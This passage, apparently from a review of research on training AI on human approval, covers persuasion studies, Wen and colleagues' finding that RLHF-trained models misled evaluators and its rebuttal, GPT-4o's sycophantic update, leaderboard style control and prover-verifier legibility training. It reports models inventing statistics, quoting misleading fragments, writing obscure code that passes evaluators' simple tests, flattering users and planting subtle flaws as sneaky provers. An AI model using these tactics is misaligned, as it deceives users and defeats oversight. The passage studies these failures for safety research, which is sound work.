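Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did when it argued for the correct answer, and harmed them more when it argued for a wrong one. The help and the harm almost cancel out. If we treat choosing the persuader's answer as acceptance, the averages give a d′ of about 1.06 both for people working alone and for those talking to Claude, while c falls from 0 to about −0.4. On average, Claude pulled people towards its side without making them better at judging which side was right. The people working alone received no suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Claude's arguments from the effect of hearing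 which answer it favoured.

As the quiz went on, people got better at telling whether Claude was arguing for a correct or a wrong answer. Its success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, but its success in arguing for correct ones didn't fall significantly. A higher threshold for being persuaded would be unlikely to produce this pattern on its own. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with a second model, DeepSeek v3, but not with human persuaders.

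### What a policy would learn from these evaluators

None of these experiments trained a policy on the evaluators' verdicts. They show how evaluators respond to a given set of explanations, whereas a policy in training can change its explanations until they score better.

Based on the JUPE results, adding a plain justification to every answer would raise overall approval from about 67% to 78% without making any more answers correct. A policy rewarded for approval would therefore learn to explain itself if it could choose to. It could then gain more approval by getting more answers right, since judges still accepted correct answers about 17 points more often than wrong ones, or by finding explanations that these judges are especially bad at checking. The experiments don't measure which is easier to learn, but that probably depends on how hard the questions are for the policy.

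The weak results for rhetoric are little reassurance about training. A policy usually trains against a single reward model, so it needs only a style that works on that one. It doesn't need a style that persuades every evaluator, which may not exist, since the fourteen judges disagreed about which of the 41 techniques worked best. The policy also gets far more attempts than the researchers made. And while the people in the quiz became warier of Claude's wrong arguments within ten questions, a reward model keeps the same weaknesses until developers retrain it.

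## What models learn when they are trained on approval

Wen and colleagues did let models adapt to their evaluators. They trained small language models to earn simulated human approval, then had people judge answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a contest problem.

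The training reward came from one of three sources:

- Task-specific reward (reading): a reward model that imitated people who had judged similar answers and arguments in an earlier study of AI debate.
- General reward (reading): a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models.
- Test reward (programming): a program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests for that problem, and 0 otherwise.

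The reward for passing two easy tests correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated less strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.49).

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten computing students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct verdicts and had turned away applicants who just agreed with the model in a trial round.

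| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific (reading) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General (reading) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. Evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

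If we assume that correctness didn't change, these figures also show which answers received the extra approval, because accepting another correct answer removes an error and accepting another wrong one adds an error. In programming, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. As a share of all answers, acceptances of wrong answers rose by 8.4 points with the general reward, and acceptances of correct ones rose by 1.0 point. With the task-specific reward, acceptances of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, while acceptances of correct ones fell by 4.8 points.

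Evaluators here accepted many more wrong answers but hardly any more correct ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart. This is worse than what happened in the JUPE experiment, where the AI judges accepted more of both.

Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the increase in their errors. The increase was also widespread rather than limited to a few gullible people. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors after the training.

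### How the trained models won approval

The reading models invented evidence even before training, but it was often nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, their invented evidence was more convincing. One model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator gave those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained models also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, which is harder to catch because an evaluator who looks up the quotation will find it.

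Some of the changes would have improved a correct answer. The untrained models sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, so evaluators could easily see that something was wrong. The trained models argued consistently for one option, which made their wrong answers harder to reject, and any faults in their causal reasoning were subtler.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to follow than the untrained model's, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code wrote a few simple tests instead, and the model had learned through its reward to pass such tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's passed 58.3%. Yet evaluators approved the trained model's program after it passed every test they wrote, and found the mistake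 in the untrained model's program, which was neatly divided into parts. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

So we can't assume that training on approval produces persuasive or even readable work. It favours whatever passes the check evaluators actually carry out. Here, obscurity helped because it led evaluators to replace a good check with a poor one.

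Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. The models then answered correctly more often and misled evaluators far less, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward didn't depend on the argument, so the model never learned to argue well, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Rewarding correctness alone therefore doesn't prevent false rejections.

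A method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. This result fits the idea that a model can mislead people without representing what it does as deception, although the method may not transfer from one model to another.

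### A dispute about what the models could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the training setup may explain much of this. They had planned to build on the experiment but ran into odd behaviour. The starting model for the reading task answered "B" 88.5% of the time. After training, their copies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

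The code suggested why. During training, the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, it judged that about 88% did not. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without any of the story, so they could not check whether a quotation was real or an answer was right.

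A policy in this position can only learn to argue better for its guess, because it usually can't work out the correct answer and the reward wouldn't reflect it if it did. As published, the paper described this setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and didn't mention that the story was missing.

Chandna and colleagues then trained their own versions, using the general reward:

| Run | Access to the story | Model and instructions | Accuracy during training |
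|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Original | Fell slightly as the reward rose |
| Fully corrected | Complete for both | New | Rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward |
| Partly corrected | Shortened and hidden, as in the original | New | Stayed close to chance |

The corrected run reverses the original result, but Chandna and colleagues changed several things at once. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Their instructions to the reward model also describe a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, which removes much of the advantage of inventing one. A comparison of the two corrected runs shows that the large difference in accuracy came from access to the story. Even without the story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward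 rose. Either the new model or the new instructions must have prevented that, but the researchers didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the original study's human evaluations, task-specific reward or training on programs. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna's team says it would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect in that task.

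Without human evaluations of the model's wrong answers, the corrected run can't show whether those answers became more misleading. Chandna and colleagues checked whether reward rose while accuracy fell. A policy whose accuracy improves from 49% to 72% passes that check, but its arguments for the 28% of answers it still gets wrong could have become much more convincing.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They wanted to know whether a policy trained under weak supervision would deceive people, and they had neither instructed it to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They hid the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also said that shortened inputs are common in training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

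Supervision is often weak because evaluators approve summaries of documents they haven't read. A reward model that can't see the document is an extreme case of this, but that doesn't justify hiding the document from the model being trained. An evaluator's lack of time is no reason for the model to answer without reading the document, and a developer who noticed the model doing so would fix it.

The human results still describe the particular models tested. Those models were trained to satisfy a reward model that couldn't check anything, and their arguments also misled people who had the story in front of them. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading arguments by default. Training on approval seems to inform or mislead depending on what the policy and the evaluator can see. If the policy can find the answer and the evaluator can recognize it,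 being right is a good way to earn approval. If neither is possible, the policy can only learn to persuade. When the policy knows more than the evaluator can check, the formal models predict deceptive inflation, but neither team's experiments isolate that case.

### Optimizing for persuasion

People who discuss politics with a chatbot can rarely check its claims as they go. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in the UK, most of whom talked with a language model that argued for an assigned position on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The study measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion, on a scale of 0 to 100, between these people and a control group. A second language model, with web search, rated the accuracy of the chatbot's claims, and its ratings agreed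 well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies and the reward model selected one. This shifts what people read toward replies predicted to persuade them, much as retraining the chatbot would, but leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. They also fine-tuned models to imitate the conversations that had persuaded people most.

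| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (Llama 3.1) | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The GPT-4o comparison is the most striking but also the hardest to interpret. The two versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in later training, but OpenAI hasn't published what that training rewarded, so we don't know whether approval contributed to the difference. The effect on Llama is smaller, but the reward model clearly caused it.

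The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, persuasion correlated with the total number of claims, true or false. After accounting for that number, they found no evidence that false claims added to persuasion.

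The models seem to have become less accurate as a side effect of including more information. Under the combination of methods that Hackenburg and colleagues estimate to be most persuasive, a model made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conditions.

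This is close to what Klenk means by indifferent influence, since a true claim and a false one earned the same reward if they persuaded equally well. People may have been responding sensibly to what looked like evidence, but nothing in the reward ensured that the evidence was accurate.

Political opinions also aren't simply correct or wrong, so we can't tell from the study whether people ended up closer to their full-information judgment. Some may have changed their minds because they learned something true. The study shows only that optimizing for persuasion gave people more claims to rely on, and that a larger share of those claims were false.

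### When users' approval became part of the reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

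OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

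Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to some users and compare their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the model based on the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

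But the A/B tests provided little independent evidence. They relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they mostly measured the same kind of approval that the update had trained for. If users like being agreed with, they will reward agreement in training and then favor the more agreeable model in testing, which makes the update look successful. The expert testers judged the model against a description of how it should behave, and their assessments were the only evidence OpenAI describes that counted against the update.

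The case doesn't isolate the effect of approval, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and published no figures comparing versions with and without the new reward. Still, this was a widely used product, and nobody had withheld a story from a reward model. Chandna and colleagues doubt the experiment but accept that optimizing for users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems. They distinguish this from training on feedback from paid annotators, who follow instructions and don't usually rate advice about their own lives.

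OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the days after the release, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is the same idea as rating a shopping assistant after the television has arrived. OpenAI also added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

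### Correcting the votes for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, supplied the votes that trained the general reward in the reading task. Its leaderboard ranks models by users' votes, which gives developers a reason to optimize for those votes. In April 2025 the site reported that Meta had customized a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard "to optimize for human preference". In the same statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the site said that Meta should have made this clearer and that the site was updating its policies.

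The site had already begun to correct for presentation. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced "style control". The ordinary leaderboard applies the Bradley–Terry formula to whole models instead of single answers. Style control adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. With length alone, the formula is

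log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γz,

where β_A and β_B are the models' scores and γ is the estimated effect of length. The length difference, z, is A's length minus B's, divided by their combined length (before some rescaling). Dividing by the combined length makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give a z of only 0.02 in size, whereas answers of 20 and 40 tokens, which also differ by twenty, give 0.33.

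Length mattered much more than the other features. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added an answer's emoji count and emotional tone to the correction. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site still uses style control, but its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the leaderboard for models with web search stopped applying it by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena added terms to correct votes it had begun collecting during ordinary chats, in which voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using. Other leaderboards make similar adjustments, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one for length,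 formatting and loading time.

Correcting for position is easy to justify, because an answer's quality doesn't depend on whether voters see it on the left. It is harder to justify correcting for length, since an answer may be long because it repeats itself or because it includes the steps a reader needs to check it.

Suppose model A writes 400 tokens per answer and model B writes 200, so z is 0.33. Voters choose A 60% of the time, a log-odds of about 0.41. If γ is 1.2, length accounts for 0.40 of this, and the two models end up with almost the same score. This is a good correction if A's extra 200 tokens are padding. If they are the worked steps that let voters see that A is right, the correction removes credit that A deserved. The formula gives the same result in both cases because the votes and token counts are the same.

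Collecting more votes wouldn't solve this. The regression can estimate γ because each model's answers vary in length, but a model's long answers also differ from its short ones in other ways. A model may write more when a question requires an explanation, or when it has found a full solution instead of a guess. The data can show that longer answers win more often, but not what a voter would have chosen if the same answer had been padded or cut.

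Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe their analysis as observational and warn that length may correlate with real quality, as when an answer sets out its reasoning step by step. They call their correction a first step and propose randomized trials.

Some of the effect is probably bias. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with long explanations suggests this, but most of their readers couldn't check the content. People on Arena choose their own questions, and a programmer who asks for code can often run it, so steps and explanations may help Arena's users more.

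The style-controlled ranking is probably best read alongside the ordinary one. If a model ranks high on both, the length of its answers isn't the reason. If it ranks high only on the ordinary leaderboard, it may be padding its answers or explaining them well, and someone has to read them to find out which. As a training reward, the style-controlled score would have the same drawback as any general penalty on persuasiveness, and a policy could still gain from persuasive features that the controls leave out, as they did emojis at first.

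A randomized trial could separate the effect of padding from the effect of explanation. Researchers would apply the technique test by adding either empty text or worked steps to both correct and wrong answers, then have voters choose between versions of equal length. If worked steps increased votes for correct answers more than for wrong ones, and padding helped both equally, a leaderboard could correct for padding without reducing the credit for explanation.

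## Training models to write solutions that can be checked

In legibility training, a developer rewards solutions that a less capable evaluator can check, instead of correcting votes for style afterwards. The reward still depends on how convincing the evaluator finds a solution, so by itself it would bring back the problems of training on approval. To avoid them, the reward has to favour solutions only for being convincing in ways that wrong answers can't be, which amounts to building the technique test into training.

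Researchers in this area call the policy the prover and the evaluator the verifier. The terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted party tries to convince a weaker one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, ran the founding experiment on language models at OpenAI, using grade-school maths problems. They define the goal by two properties:

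- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Completeness guards against false rejection, and soundness guards against false acceptance. Each is easy to achieve without the other. For example, a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound. Neither people nor neural networks will satisfy both perfectly, so researchers look for a high acceptance rate on the helpful prover's correct solutions and a low one on misleading solutions. The second requirement is stricter than a low F on the policy's own mistakes, because it covers wrong solutions that a model wrote specifically to be accepted.

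### Two roles and a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went in rounds, each with two phases:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
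2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, assigning it one of two roles at random for each problem. The helpful role called for a correct solution, and the sneaky role for a wrong one with a subtle flaw.

Both models were reset to their initial weights at the start of each round, and only the verifier's training examples changed. If a trick fooled the verifier in one round, the next round's training examples included it, so the sneaky prover had to find a different one.

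The reward depends on s, the amount by which the verifier's score exceeds the average for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above-average score | +s | −s |
| Wrong, above-average score | −s | +s |
| Correct or wrong, score no better than average | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the helpful prover learns to write correct solutions in a confident tone because the verifier scores them higher. The sneaky prover can use the same tone in incorrect solutions. In the next round, the verifier trains on both and learns that the tone doesn't predict correctness. A correct chain of steps is harder to imitate, because a wrong answer needs a false step somewhere and the verifier can learn to look for it.

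The last row of the table is a compromise. A correct but unconvincing solution loses a full point, while a wrong one that scores slightly above average loses less. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. Under that reward, the two roles quickly settled into different styles, which a very small classifier could tell apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learns to recognize the sneaky style instead of the errors. With the reward in the table, the styles were nearly indistinguishable by the last round.

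A theorem supports the general design. Suppose the verifier commits to a way of scoring, and the prover then responds with whatever earns the most reward in each role. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. Soundness is necessary because if the verifier gave any credit to some wrong solution, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to it. But the theorem assumes that the reward always puts correctness first and that provers can produce any solution. It also does not guarantee that training will find the equilibrium.

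The researchers therefore attacked the trained verifiers with new provers that had only the sneaky role. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool. Within a limit of 8,000 training steps, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack after the initial round, while some attacks still worked on smaller verifiers until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and the solutions were hard to read. Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth the size of the one in the main run. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

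They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, without assigning it a role. In each round, they trained the prover on the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then added its solutions, labelled as correct or wrong, to the verifier's training examples. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, so retraining the verifier on labelled mistakes helps even without a sneaky role. However, they found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions.

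A sneaky role can also target the opposite error, false rejection. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a sneaky searcher looks for evidence that is sufficient to answer a question but so difficult that the model reading it wrongly declines to answer. Training against such a searcher should reduce these errors.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

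The small verifier is meant to stand in for people, so Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments of solutions from 75 people, who had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each version of the model, so accuracy is a fair measure here.

The researchers first tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. As training went on, its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right. People took longer to judge these solutions and, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized ones.

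The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as they judged the starting model's solutions, though the starting model solved far fewer problems. This comparison may understate the benefit, because the trained model's remaining mistakes were probably subtler. Subtler mistakes may also explain part of the decline in people's accuracy under correctness-only training, but unintelligible text surely contributed.

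The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the training rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The sneaky solution in round 1 correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then states that 5 × 9 is 36. The one in round 3 gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is right, but a reader has to check the problem again to see that the first multiplication uses 5 instead of 3. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, so the later solutions were mostly sound with a flaw in one place.

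People also became worse at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with only ten people and a one-minute limit. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that practice or fatigue may have affected the results, because participants saw the rounds in order over about a month. The human results for convincingness alone come from the same pilot. The main test therefore shows that people could judge the helpful prover's own mistakes, but there is no good measurement of how well they judge wrong solutions that a model wrote to fool them. Unlike people, the verifier trains on such solutions in every round.

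### Where the labels come from

This training relies on known answers. It counts a solution as correct if the final answer matches the known one, even if two errors in the working cancel out. Such a solution earns the helpful prover the same reward as a valid one with the same score. Kirchner and colleagues can only hope that legible writing carries over to problems without known answers, because they didn't test this.

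Later work on proofs replaces the answer key with expert grades. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound overall but with small errors or omitted details, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. A verifier learned to predict these grades, and its predictions then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. Clarity is part of the grade, since a valid proof that skips a lemma might get only 0.5.

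The first version of the verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while citing flaws that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the cited flaws were real. As the proof writer improved, the researchers ran both models many times to label new proofs whose flaws a single check might miss, then retrained the verifier on those proofs. In the last two iterations, these automatic labels replaced human grading. The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the researchers didn't test whether its proofs had become easier for people to check.

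### The legibility tax

Training for legibility reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the method kept about half of the improvement from correctness-only training.

One likely reason is that a language model uses the same text to work out its answer and to present it, and the most useful notes for finding an answer may not be the clearest way to present it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that their estimate of the tax may be too pessimistic for this reason. One model could instead solve the problem in its own way, and a second model could write up the result.

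Models not trained for legibility show a similar tension. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models increasingly long portions of a strong model's reasoning and recorded how often they reached the right answer. Across 12 strong models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weak models (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate at 81% but ranked eleventh in usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first with 70% accuracy, so a model can be both accurate and useful to weaker models.

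Reasoning that helps a weak model continue a solution may also help it check one, but the evidence varies by subject. Roytburg and colleagues found that on maths problems, weak checkers caught more errors in the more useful reasoning, and a smaller share of their alarms were false. On logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, with errors that the researchers had inserted, the share of false alarms was also lower but the checkers caught no more errors, so completeness improved but soundness did not. On graduate-level science questions, the benefit disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. These results are all correlations, and the study had no human checkers.

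### Separating the solver from the translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the two-model idea into practice. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, turns the solver's rough work into a clear solution. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role, it argues for a wrong one. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

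A translation is faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, whether or not that answer is correct. Kim and Lee therefore redefine completeness so that the verifier has to accept the translator's solution only when its answer is correct. They prove that the new game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and both completeness and soundness hold.

They tested the method with small models, using Llama 2 7B as solver and translator and Qwen2 1.5B as verifier.

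| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover in an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost vanished. We would expect this from a model whose task is to copy the answer, and it doesn't show that the translations are easy to check. Kim and Lee also point out that their single prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score and so exaggerated the tax.

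They didn't test the translations on people, and one of their published samples is discouraging. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lent over two days, given that it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives the 42 and the 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps and answers 126. The text before the answer therefore supports the wrong answer at least as well as the right one, and fails the technique test. One sample can't show how common this is, but the reward doesn't directly require the missing line.

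The reward also gives the translator little reason to make a faithful translation of a wrong answer look doubtful. When the solver is wrong, a translation loses up to about 1.7 points if its verifier score is above average, but always loses 2 if the score is below average. The penalty is smallest when the translation sounds slightly more convincing than average. The reward therefore discourages the translator from admitting that a step doesn't follow, even though this would be more useful to an evaluator.

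### Whether the explanation must show how the answer was found

Kim and Lee instruct the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer. The translator could therefore replace the solver's actual method with a neater one. This isn't obviously dishonest. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish an explainable model, which explains how it reasoned, from a legible one, whose solution people can check regardless of how the model found it.

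If the evaluator can check every step, it doesn't matter where the steps came from. Counting the factors of 5 in 100! proves that it ends in 24 zeros, even if the model first found the number by multiplying everything out. Mathematicians routinely publish proofs that leave out the false starts. An evaluator who learned how the model found the answer would have no reason to withdraw their verdict, so the explanation passes the route test.

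It matters much more when the evaluator can check only part of the argument and trusts the model for the rest. Suppose a model picks a recommendation for the town's main street because the resident seems to favour it, and a translator writes a balanced review of the evidence. Every sentence may be true, but the resident will probably assume that the evidence led to the recommendation, and that someone weighed the studies they can't read. The translation has hidden the real reason for the recommendation, which the resident would want to know. A sentence such as "I checked this twice" is worse, because it is a claim about the process and may be false.

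Separating the solver from the translator can make it easier to learn how the answer was found. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training a model's working notes to look good could teach it to hide its intentions. If a developer trains only the translator on the verifier's scores, that training doesn't push the solver's notes to look good, and the developer can keep them for inspection.

### Accepting a claim only on passed checks

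Even after legibility training, a user has to decide whether to accept each answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a rule for this decision. The user chooses small checks and the model supplies the details needed for each one. Only passed checks count towards acceptance, so persuasive writing adds nothing by itself. The user rejects the claim if any check fails, or if they reach their limit on the number of checks without enough evidence.

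The rule allows for people making mistakes. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the user carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the user does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check counts as a pass, so a false claim passes with probability at most

p = 1 − c(1 − q).

The probability that a false claim passes n checks in a row is at most pⁿ. The user sets a limit in advance, such as 5%, and accepts the claim once it has passed enough checks for pⁿ to be no higher than the limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps the probability of accepting a false claim within the limit whatever the model writes, even if it adapts its replies to earlier questions.

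In the main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organizer lists all J requirements, for instance that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. For each check, the organizer draws one requirement at random and compares the entries the model cites with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so each draw finds a problem with probability at least 1/J, and q is 1 − 1/J. Suppose J is 100 and the organizer carries out 90% of checks correctly. Then p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.991.

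| Checks | Highest chance that a bad schedule passes them all | Guaranteed chance that a good schedule passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 90% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 59% |
| 20 | 83.5% | 12% |
| 332 | 5.0% | Practically 0% |

The organizer would need 332 passed checks to reach the 5% limit, more than the 20 that the example allows. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

Each added check also gives the organizer another chance to misread a good entry and reject a correct schedule. The last column, 0.9ⁿ, is a lower bound on the probability that a correct schedule passes n checks, assuming the model always supplies the right records. The bound counts every slip as a rejection, although many slips would still end in a pass. But a user who keeps adding checks to be safe gradually loses any assurance that a correct answer will pass.

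Random checks work better when an error shows up in many places. To check a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers), a user can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones. If the product is wrong, at least half of the possible lists reveal it. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five such checks limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 3.3% and still guarantee that a correct product passes 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full is an exact check, but they assume that a person does it correctly only about 94% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk. These reliability figures are illustrative because no people took part.

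Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar conclusion about spot checks in a different setting, where human judgments define what is correct and an algorithm does the checking. A few checks are enough if changing a small share of those judgments wouldn't change the result. The claim about the schedule isn't robust in this way, because a single conflict would make it false.

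A clear explanation can still help under Zhang and colleagues' rule by making each check easier to carry out. In this example, clarity mainly prevents false rejections. If the organizer never made mistakes, a good schedule would be certain to pass, provided the model kept supplying the right records. Bad schedules would be only slightly easier to catch, because the organizer would still need 299 passed checks, down from 332. Presentation can also do harm, because a model could give accurate replies in a form that is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues require c to hold even against such replies, and an average success rate from friendly conversations wouldn't establish that.

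Questioning without prescribed checks gives no such guarantee. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one model questioned another about its answer and could accept the answer at any time. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only cases where Sonnet never changed its answer. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the replies. If so, asking for more explanation would mostly have produced more text that it couldn't judge.

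## What debate adds when both sides try to persuade

When Haiku questioned Sonnet, no one told Haiku which replies were wrong. Debate addresses this by adding a second model, as capable as the first, to argue against it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way. Two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements. The evaluator, whom debate papers call the judge, then picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. After training, the developer can use the model's answers without holding a debate.

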